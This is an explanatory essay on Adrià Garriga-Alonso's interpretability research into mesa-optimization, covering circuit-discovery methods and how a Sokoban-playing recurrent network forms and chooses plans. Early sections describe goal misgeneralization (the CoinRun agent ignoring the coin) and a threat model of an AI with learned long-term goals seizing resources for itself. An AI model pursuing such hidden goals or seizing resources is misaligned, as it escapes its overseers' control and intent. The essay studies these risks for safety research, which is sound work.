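# Adrià Garriga-Alonso's work on networks that learn to plan, as a test of mesa-optimization

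## Why does Garriga-Alonso study networks that plan?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an AI safety researcher who has studied whether neural networks develop their own goals during training, and how to tell if they do. He did a PhD at Cambridge on Bayesian neural networks, according to FAR.AI's profile page, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*. He then worked at two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and is now independent.

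Garriga-Alonso works in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. His work on planning centres on a small network that FAR.AI trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. He and his co-authors treat this network as a model organism, meaning a system that shows the property of interest and is simple enough to study fully. The property comes from a 2019 theoretical paper, and the reasons for the project are hard to understand without it.

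### Goals that training might produce

Training adjusts a network's parameters so that the network scores better on an objective its developers chose. The developers do not specify how it should do this. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if the method that training finds is itself a kind of optimization. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible parameters. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is also an optimizer.

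Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did that searching. Similarly, training makes image classifiers accurate, but most of them don't optimize anything themselves. So good performance alone is not evidence that a network is a mesa-optimizer.

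If a network is a mesa-optimizer, its internal objective will be whatever objective produced good scores during training. Nobody wrote that objective down, and it may differ from the one the developers used to train the network. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two match, while outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Hubinger and colleagues compare the situation to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, though humans mostly do not value fitness as such and sometimes decide to have no children. They use the analogy mainly to explain the concepts, and say it would not survive intense scrutiny.

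Something close to this has also happened in real systems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from rewards. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gave the same basic result.

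The CoinRun experiment does not establish that the agent is a misaligned mesa-optimizer. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, as acting capably while *appearing* to optimize a different reward. An agent could run to the right because it searches over routes and scores them by how far right they end, or because training gave it a set of reflexes that together make it run right. It is also hard to tell from behaviour which wrong goal the agent has. "Move to the tall wall" would explain the basic result as well as "move right" does, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour the latter. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies for the coin, so the network may not have a single goal.

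A plan is a sequence of future actions that a network represents and will take unless something changes the plan. Search is a procedure that evaluates several plans and picks the best. A commuter can have a plan for getting home without comparing any routes that evening. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, makes much the same distinction. Hubinger and colleagues include search in their definition of a mesa-optimizer, so finding a plan inside a network is only a step towards finding a mesa-optimizer.

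### The argument from resource-seeking

Garriga-Alonso gave his reasons in a short talk on 9 December 2023, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, which he also said was about "empirically testing mesa-optimizers". His argument there is compressed, so I think it is fairest to spell it out in steps.

Suppose an AI system has acquired long-term goals that people don't really understand, and it makes plans to achieve them. Gathering resources is a useful step toward a great many goals, an old idea in AI safety called the instrumental convergence thesis. The system might therefore seize resources and use them for its own ends, without any human having intended it. Garriga-Alonso considered this the most likely source of existential risk *without human intervention*. He added that such risk was "by no means all or even most" of the total, but he thought it would be good to eliminate it completely.

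The argument applies only if models acquire long-term goals, and Garriga-Alonso wanted to study whether they do in practice and how we could tell. He said people had discussed the worry for a long time but had done very little empirical work on it. Ideally, researchers could take any model and find out whether it is goal-directed.

Experiments on a puzzle-playing network can test whether ordinary training produces a system that plans towards a goal, and whether researchers can find that goal by looking inside the network. They can't test whether such a system would seek power, because Sokoban offers no way to gain power and the task ends once the boxes are on their squares. The claim that systems with goals will seek resources therefore still depends on the general thesis.

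In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, Garriga-Alonso wrote that he expected AI to surpass humans at tasks such as technological research and social persuasion within a few decades. Such an AI would understand human values clearly, he wrote, but "we don't know how to accurately point to them" and train the system to optimize for them. (He has since become much less worried, according to Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*.) He described his main goal as understanding "whether (and how) neural networks acquire goals and agency". He reasoned that for humans to lose control, an AI probably has to think explicitly about what its goals are and how to reach them. If researchers could read off those goals, he thought, they might find a way to satisfy them that also let humanity flourish, or they might change them.

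Garriga-Alonso also allows that networks in practice may have no very salient goals and do no planning, in which case either "we're probably in a safer world" or the routes to catastrophe are different. The project is therefore worth doing whatever the result, though a negative result would be harder to interpret than a positive one. Hubinger and colleagues admit in a footnote that they assume search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour they fear. A network that does no search might still push the world steadily in a bad direction. Garriga-Alonso's mention of different routes is compatible with that possibility, but he doesn't explore it.

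### Planted rewards and candidate plans

The method he described in 2023 relies on probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some feature from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. For example, researchers might train a probe to tell from a chess network's activations whether the king is in check. Training a probe to read what a network *values* is much harder, because researchers usually have no correct answers to train or test it with.

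To get around this, he would start with networks where the answer was known. He would build a toy model with a reward represented inside it, then test whether interpretability probes could recover that reward. He could then try the successful probes on more realistic models, use what he learned to build better toy models, and repeat the process.

By the time of the talk, Garriga-Alonso had found it "very easy" to work out how his first toy models planned, but he had come to think those models were unrealistic. This is a weakness of the approach, because someone who plants a reward in a network will tend to plant it neatly, and a probe that finds a neat reward may miss one that training has spread across many parts of a network. So he had moved on to a network that would have learned any planning it did through training. He was replicating a 2019 DeepMind system that played Sokoban better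 when given extra time to think, which made him suspect that it was improving its actions step by step.

He also hypothesized that the probes would find candidate plans inside the network, each with an evaluation of how well it served the network's objectives. This nearly restates Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, in which a system searches over candidates and evaluates them against an objective. The hypothesis can be tested, since finding plans without evaluations, or only a single plan, would count against the network being a mesa-optimizer in the full sense.

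Garriga-Alonso avoided language models because "it seems hard to probe for their goals ... whatever they are". In Sokoban, the training reward is explicit, and a researcher can say in advance what a plan would look like, down to the squares a box should cross. Nobody could specify a chatbot's plans in comparable detail. The size of the network also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues note in their slides that the Sokoban network has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, which is itself a tiny language model by present standards.

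The trained network was ready by July 2024. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave a broader reason for studying it, which recalls the CoinRun case. They argued that predicting how advanced networks will generalize to new situations requires understanding how they reason. In announcing the release, the team presented it as an early step in a longer agenda to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify those goals or the planning procedure to align them with the intended objective. The later conference slides give a more modest aim, to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. That aim omits modification, the part that would actually fix a misaligned system.

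### Circuits, and how to know when one is right

Each of these aims requires a way to show which parts of a network do a given job, and a way to detect when such a claim is false. Garriga-Alonso had worked on both before he began studying planning in networks.

The central concept is the circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Researchers find out what belongs to a circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network's activity to see what depends on it. Ablation can show that the network uses some information, while a probe can only show that the information is present.

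In 2022, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, turned this into a general test for explanations. In their view, researchers kept proposing interpretations of networks without a good way to measure how well they fitted. An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if one component carries only the last word of a sentence, then replacing its activity with its activity on another sentence that ends in the same word should not change the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes the replacements that a hypothesis permits and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If it changes, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes how the team tried the method on a small language model and on a network that classifies sequences of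 parentheses.

Causal scrubbing needs a person to come up with the hypothesis. The next project, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), with Garriga-Alonso as last author, automated part of the search. The paper describes a routine that most circuit research followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a metric for it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then run a long series of overwriting experiments to remove everything the behaviour does not need. The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the removal.

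One of their test cases was GPT-2 Small's handling of sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model tends to complete with a number above 17. For each prompt there is a corrupted counterpart that does not call for the behaviour. ACDC treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
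2. Start at the output node of the full graph and take one of the edges leading into it.
3. Overwrite what flows along that edge with its stored value from the corrupted prompt, and measure how far the output moves from that of the full model.
4. If the removal increases the gap by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then work backwards through the remaining nodes to the input.

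ACDC measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If G is the full model, H is the graph as pruned so far, and H′ is the same graph without the edge under test, ACDC deletes the edge when D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ. A larger threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. This is an impressive result for a procedure that has no understanding of the model, but Conmy and colleagues also report weaknesses. ACDC tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. It is also sensitive to the threshold, the metric and the choice of corrupted prompts. On two small artificial networks, it did badly with corrupted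 activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when the researchers overwrote activations with zeros instead.

Conmy and colleagues also had an imperfect benchmark for ACDC. They scored it against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and those people often said that their understanding was incomplete. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, a 2024 paper listed on FAR.AI's page *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, tested three hand-made circuits and found that two failed to match the full model's behaviour even on benign inputs.

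Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, dealt with this by making networks whose circuits are known in advance. Garriga-Alonso proposed the initial idea. An existing tool, Tracr, could compile a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. But most of those weights are zero, so the result looks little like a trained network. The InterpBench team trained new networks to reproduce the internal computation of the compiled ones. They assigned each part of the known program to a part of the new network, overwrote matching parts in the compiled and new networks, and penalised the new network whenever the two outputs disagreed. Earlier researchers had used this method, but unassigned parts of the network could still contribute to the output. The team therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they overwrote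 an unassigned part.

The benchmark has 86 such networks, and the team scored five discovery methods on 16 of them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to mask out, although the two had performed about equally in the 2023 comparison. A newer gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues concede that their networks are very small and run only one algorithm each. They call the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on a frontier model. That seems right, but passing gives much less assurance that a method will work on such a model.

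The planted circuits of InterpBench serve the same purpose as the planted rewards of the 2023 talk, which is to hide a known answer in a network and see which tools can find it. This comparison is mine. In the talk, Garriga-Alonso mentioned the ACDC paper only at the end, as another of his interests, and did not connect it to the planted rewards. Circuit discovery could also make only a limited contribution to the search for goals, because ACDC needs a person to name the behaviour first, supply prompts with and without it, and interpret the resulting wiring diagram. Neither the naming nor the interpreting is easy when the behaviour is "weighing up plans".

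Automated circuit discovery has since become an active research area, but some of the same problems remain. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Garriga-Alonso, judged that the field's methods still needed conceptual and practical improvement. *CircuitKIT* (2026) brings thirteen discovery algorithms into one library with shared tests. *MechRL* (2026) criticises existing methods for starting from scratch on every new behaviour, and trains a single policy that transfers to behaviours it was not trained on. Components can also interact, which is a problem for ACDC because it tests one edge at a time. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) offers a method that accounts for these interactions.

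Garriga-Alonso later connected the Sokoban work with testing interpretability tools. On his page for the research mentoring programme MATS, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he writes that the directions he and his colleagues found by hand in the network's activity had much more causal effect than those they got from probes. He attributes this to correlations between concepts, which can lead a probe to the wrong direction. He proposes using the hand-found directions as known answers for checking a better kind of probe. The Sokoban network would then serve the purpose his toy networks once did, although nobody planted anything in it.

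## What shows that the Sokoban network plans?

In Sokoban, the player has to move boxes onto marked squares called targets. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull one, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also be a mistake, because it may block the only corridor to another box. This is why researchers often use the game to study planning.

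FAR.AI's network played levels from a public set made at DeepMind. Each level is a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the network gained 1 point for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off, and gained 10 for solving the level. It also lost 0.1 points for every step. These rewards favour quick solutions but don't depend on how the network finds them.

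### A network with no built-in model of the game

A conventional planning program has a model of its environment and a search algorithm that uses the model to try out moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without being given either. They used standard components to design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the type of network that FAR.AI later trained.

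The network receives the board as an image with one pixel per square. It also has a hidden state, a set of numbers that carries over from one pass to the next. The hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. The layers are convolutional, which means they update each square from the small patch of squares around it, using the same learned weights everywhere.

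DRC(3,3) has three of these layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move. If *f* is one run through the stack, *s* the hidden state and *i* the encoded image of the board, the state at step *t* is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

A final stage uses this state to choose a move. Information travels only a short distance in each pass, except through a shortcut that spreads summaries of the whole board. The network would therefore plausibly need several passes to work out a long route.

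Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 42.8% of the hardest set, while a non-recurrent network with more than twice as many parameters solved 97.9% and 26.2%. But versions of the two networks that did equally well on ordinary levels also did about equally well on harder ones, so the gap does not show that recurrence gives a special advantage on hard puzzles.

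Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think. Their DRC(3,3) network, trained only on levels with four boxes, lost just 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. When they made DRC networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start, the networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. These results were a good reason to look for a plan inside the network.

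### What extra time changes

Taufeeque and colleagues replicated the effect with thinking steps, in which the network sees the starting position repeatedly and cannot move. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on 50,000 medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, and more than six did not help further. The network solved 6.9% of levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them, a net gain of 4.7 percentage points. On another 19% of levels, it solved the puzzle either way but scored higher after thinking.

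The benefit of extra computing time appeared within the first 70 million training steps, less than a twentieth of the full run. It kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the network got better at choosing moves without the extra time, so fewer medium levels required it.

The levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. In one of these levels, the network without thinking steps immediately pushes a box one square to the right, which makes it impossible for a second box to reach its target. With thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it placed its first three boxes later on average than it did without them, and the fourth earlier. The extra steps seem to prevent greedy early placements that would make the level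 unsolvable.

### Pacing

The network sometimes moves the player in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. This is odd because each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behaviour pacing and hypothesize that the network uses it to get more time to compute.

The network made 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, not counting redundant ones. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when a plan would be least developed. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early cycles.

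Wherever the network walked a cycle of N steps, the researchers also tried making it stand still for N thinking steps instead. If the cycle matters only because it gives the network time, the network should then carry on as though it had walked. In at least 60% of levels, it went through exactly the same positions for at least the next 30 steps. This is a demanding comparison, because 30 steps is the median solution length on the ordinary training levels.

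The best-known figure from the test is 82.4%, the share of substitutions after which the network started no new cycle during the next N steps. The researchers had replaced every cycle, so they were testing whether the network would begin pacing again. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, the blog post announcing the work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) wrote that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when the network had to think first, which sounds as if the other 18% took place anyway.

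The substitution test is good evidence that the extra passes matter and that the moves in a cycle often don't. It is weaker evidence that training produced pacing *because* pacing provides time. A network with no settled plan might wander until it has one, and letting it stand still during the extra passes would end that wandering too. In either case, the network's later moves depend on computation that takes several passes.

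### Reading future moves from the hidden state

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state to find out what the extra passes produce. Their most important probe takes the network's activations at one square and predicts whether a box will later leave that square, and in which direction. The researchers get the correct answers by letting the network finish the level and recording what happened. Applied to every square, the probe gives a map of arrows showing the boxes' predicted routes.

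Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the predicted pushes happen) with recall R (how many of the actual pushes the probe predicts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The box-direction probe scored 86.4%. This is hard to explain if the network only reacts to the current position, because such a network would not need to represent pushes many moves ahead.

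The probe also helps to explain why the network paces, or walks in circles. The decoded plan became more accurate faster during these cycles, with the probe's F1 score rising by 1.40 percentage points per step, against 0.84 at comparable times in levels where the network was not pacing.

To test whether the network uses the information that the probe reads, the researchers edited the network's activations. A linear probe has a learned direction for each possible answer and measures how far a square's activations point along it. The researchers pushed the activations along one of these directions so that the probe would read, for example, "a box will leave this square to the left". They then let the network continue playing and checked whether it did what the edited plan implied.

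Taufeeque and colleagues measured the causal effect of interventions made with two probes. Interventions with the box-direction probe scored 43.7% on average and 77.8% at best, while those with a similar probe for the agent's own directions scored 7.1% on average and 20.7% at best. The routes of the boxes therefore seem to be the part of the plan that drives behaviour. However, even a perfect map of box directions would be an incomplete plan, because it leaves out the order in which to move the boxes and the agent's path between them.

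Taufeeque and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that re-expresses a network's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are intended to have clearer meanings than the network's own units. For features that indicate the agent's next move, however, the autoencoder's F1 scores were 5.9 points lower on average than those of single raw channels. A probe that combined all the channels also did no better than the single channels. These features concern only the next move, so they are not evidence of a plan, but they do show that one channel can have a clear meaning. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later found the plan itself in individual channels (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025).

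Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to run the network on larger boards. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but its final stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so they replaced that stage with much simpler probes that read the next action from the hidden state. The modified network solved only 59 of 480 levels (12%) in which both sides were longer than 10 squares, but it had never trained on such boards. The recurrent layers' computation is evidently not tied to one board size.

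Other researchers can check these results, because Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, in *Trained learned planners*, released the networks, the probes and the autoencoders.

### Steering a second network

Garriga-Alonso also co-authored *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study of a different DRC(3,3) network. The team trained this network for 250 million steps and set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

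Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either answer can be "never". To test whether the probes were finding this information in the network or computing it from the layout of the board, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input of the probes on the network hardly improved them, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. When the researchers forced the network to wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 additional passes.

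For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Each intervention added the probe's direction for a chosen answer to the network's activity at a square. Bush and colleagues added the direction for "never" along the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the answer that leads along it. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

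| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for the agent's path are much higher than the 7.1% from 2024, but the experiments are not really comparable. Bush and colleagues gave the network only two routes and marked one as closed. When they left out the "never" edits, which mark where not to go, success fell in both types of level, and it fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's. So the 98.8% depends heavily on those edits. The smaller drop for the box fits the 2024 finding that box directions have more influence on behaviour.

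A further experiment seems more telling because the edits improved the network's play. In each of 200 levels, a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocked the corridor and lost the level. The network solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Bush and colleagues then gave it no thinking steps but wrote part of the missing plan into the network, such as a push that moves the near box out of the way. This let the network solve levels that it otherwise failed, so editing the plan can partly substitute for the time the network needs to form it.

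They also followed the network through its first 50 million training steps. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from thinking steps. We would expect this correlation if the network uses the extra time to work on its plan, but it might also arise simply because both measures improve with training.

### A plan, but perhaps not a search

Bush and colleagues go further and argue that the network searches. In their visualizations, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they meet. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that works from both ends of a problem. Routes also change as they form. In one level, the decoded plan first had a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few passes later, the plan had a longer route that avoided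 the corridor. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target.

The network formed routes from boxes to targets even in levels with no agent, where no move was possible, although in some of these levels the routes later vanished. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network searches for ways to connect boxes with targets.

These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues chose hand-made levels to illustrate each pattern, and they describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. When the network replaces a route with a better one, it may have compared the two, or a local rule may have erased the first route because it ran into an obstacle. Pictures of the changing plan do not easily show which happened.

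The network's planning also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which it puts one box on a target, takes it off to make room for a second, and then repeatedly swaps the two. They report that such failures are rare.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious about search. They considered their evidence for a plan conclusive, since they could read the network's future moves from its hidden state and change its behaviour by editing the moves represented there. But they conceded that the probes provided very little evidence of search, and they could not rule out that the network relies on multi-step heuristics. One such heuristic might be a learned rule that sends any box at the top of an open corridor all the way down. Enough of these rules could produce a long plan without any search.

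## How does the network build and choose a plan?

The probes gave good evidence that the network has a plan, but showed little about how it makes one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also looked for several plans held at the same time, or for anything that might decide between them, and reported finding neither in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found signs of both by reading the network's weights, as they reported in *Interpreting learned search*. Taufeeque and colleagues published this work at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They call it a partial reverse-engineering, and parts of the network remain unexplained, but the account runs all the way from the picture of the board to the agent's next move.

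### Path channels

The network's hidden state has 96 channels across its three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all by hand and concluded that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. In a box-down channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it down. If a box has to go three squares right and then two down, its route appears as three active squares in a box-right channel followed by two in a box-down channel.

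| Type of channel | Number | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

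The table simplifies how the channels behave. Some mark a move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one, and many of the maps are offset from the board by a square or two, which the researchers had to correct for. To check the labels, they tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board and the network's future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the real activity, compared with 21% using the current board alone. So these channels carry information about future moves, but the labels leave much of their activity unexplained.

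Path channels also differ in how far ahead they cover. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square. Suppose the first box will cross it going right and the second, later, going down. A single map of directions could not hold both moves without a conflict. The network keeps "right" in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one, then copies "down" into a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

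The copying depends on how each layer updates its hidden state. Leaving out some details, the update at each square is

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h_new = o · tanh(c_new),

where *h* is the part of the hidden state that holds the channels, *c* is a second memory, and *f*, *i*, *j* and *o* are gates, numbers that the layer computes afresh each time. The gate *j* lies between 0 and 1, so a value near 0 keeps new information out of a channel. While "right" is active at the square, it holds down the *j* gate of the short-term box-down channel. Once the agent has made the push, the network sees the box in its new position and erases "right" from the plan. The gate then opens and the long-term "down" passes through. The second memory *c* turned out to matter fairly little: replacing it with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by about 21%, while doing the same to *i*, *j*,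 *o* or *h* left the network unable to solve any level.

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance much more than erasing the other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing a group's activity with what it would have been if the network had started from a blank hidden state one step earlier. This left the group only the information the network could compute from the board in that one step. The replacement cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them. This cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains less than half of the difference.

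The network still couldn't work without the other 37 channels, because they include the ones it reads its next move from at every step. But these 37 don't need to retain much information.

### How a route grows

Planning starts in the encoder, the two convolutional layers that turn the picture of the board into numbers. The encoder has no nonlinear step, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its weights with those of each gate it feeds to get a single 9×9 grid of weights, called a kernel, for that gate. Some of these kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and start short path segments at those squares.

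Smaller 3×3 kernels then lengthen the segments. If the box-down channel is active at one square, a forward extension kernel activates it at the square below, where the box would land after the push. A backward extension kernel activates it at the square above, from which a box could have come. Segments therefore grow from boxes towards targets and from targets back towards boxes. Other kernels add turns, for example by starting a box-right segment beside a box-down one. Their weights are much smaller, so a route tends to continue straight where it can.

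Each kernel moves the plan by only one square, but the network has path channels in all three layers, so a route can grow by several squares in one pass. This is probably one reason the network has as many as six channels for a single direction of box movement.

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model, a representation of how each action changes the situation. The network learned during training that a box pushed down ends up one square lower, and researchers can now identify the weights that encode this.

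The network derives the agent's moves from the boxes' moves. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so one set of kernels copies a box-down channel into an agent-down channel and shifts it up one square. The agent channels also extend their own paths, which connect the agent to the box it has to push. Four other channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread that move across the board for the final stage to use. When the researchers edited these last four channels to specify a different move, the edit worked 99.7% of the time.

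### Choosing between two routes

Because segments grow in several directions, the network often has more than one route for a box. In an example level from Taufeeque and colleagues, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. By the second pass, both routes are visible in the channels, and "down" and "right" have similar activations at the box's square.

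Through the kernels that connect them, the short-term path channels for each direction, on average, reinforce themselves and suppress those for the other three directions at the same square. The result goes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that pushes numbers towards 0 or 1. A direction with a slight lead therefore extends it until it is the only one left, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. In this level, "down" wins the tie with "right" because the weights happen to reinforce it a little more. The network has chosen a direction at the box's square by the sixth pass and keeps extending the route until the eighth.

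To check this, the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, so the network uses those weights to choose between routes, at least in this level. Long-term channels do not compete. If they did, the first box's move in the crossing example would erase the second box's move before it was needed.

### Backing out of a dead end

A route can also run into a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues built a 20×20 level in which this happens to the route growing backwards from the target:

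1. The route reaches a junction where it can continue straight up or turn. The straight extension has the larger weights, so it wins and the route goes up.
2. The route meets a wall, turns, and continues until it meets a second wall.
3. At the second wall, the channel takes on a strongly negative value. The same kernels that extend routes carry this value back along the route and weaken it.
4. Back at the junction, the original direction loses strength and the turn takes over. The new route connects with the one growing from the box, which completes the plan.

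When the researchers made the values at the wall positive instead, the network drew its plan straight through the wall.

A single hand-picked level could be unrepresentative, so the researchers also looked for similar events in 512 levels. They took cases where part of a plan lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. When they made the neighbour's value positive, the plan survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They note that negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as competition between directions and avoiding positions that make the level unsolvable, and they expect that excluding those cases would raise the short-term figure. That is plausible, but they did not report doing it, so the evidence for pruning is much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

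*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier FAR.AI work from February 2023, describes a similar mechanism in a small maze-solving network. The network fills dead ends with negative values, and at each junction the negative value continues only if every branch beyond it is negative. Its mazes have no loops, so once the dead ends are filled, only the correct route is left. The competition between directions matters in Sokoban because a level may have many open routes between a box and a target, and pruning alone could not pick one of them.

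### What found the mechanism

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought that circuit analysis, for which they cited the ACDC paper as an example, would probably reveal more about how the network makes plans. In their later paper, which does not cite ACDC, they looked through the channels one by one, guessed what each one marked, and plotted the weights between them. They then tested the guesses by ablation and by editing activations and weights.

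The mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues found is still a circuit, but ACDC probably would not have saved them much work. It might have identified the connection from one box-down channel to another as important, but someone would still have had to discover that the connection moves a value one square down the board. Reading the weights also has the advantage that the same weights operate on every board, while a circuit found by running a model on particular prompts may hold only for similar prompts. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest the network as a test case for future work on automating this kind of interpretability.

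The researchers also compared the hand-labelled channels with the 2024 probes. They edited the network's activity at 10,000 moments of play and measured how often they could change its next action.

| What the researchers edited | Box moves | Agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Direction found by a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The agent probe's figure is its best-case score from 2024, and the box probe's is slightly above its 2024 best case. For boxes, the channels' advantage is smaller than it looks because each score has a margin of error of more than two points, but for the agent it is large. The agent channels would probably have scored even higher if the test had excluded moments when the agent was pushing a box, since they control its moves only when it isn't pushing one.

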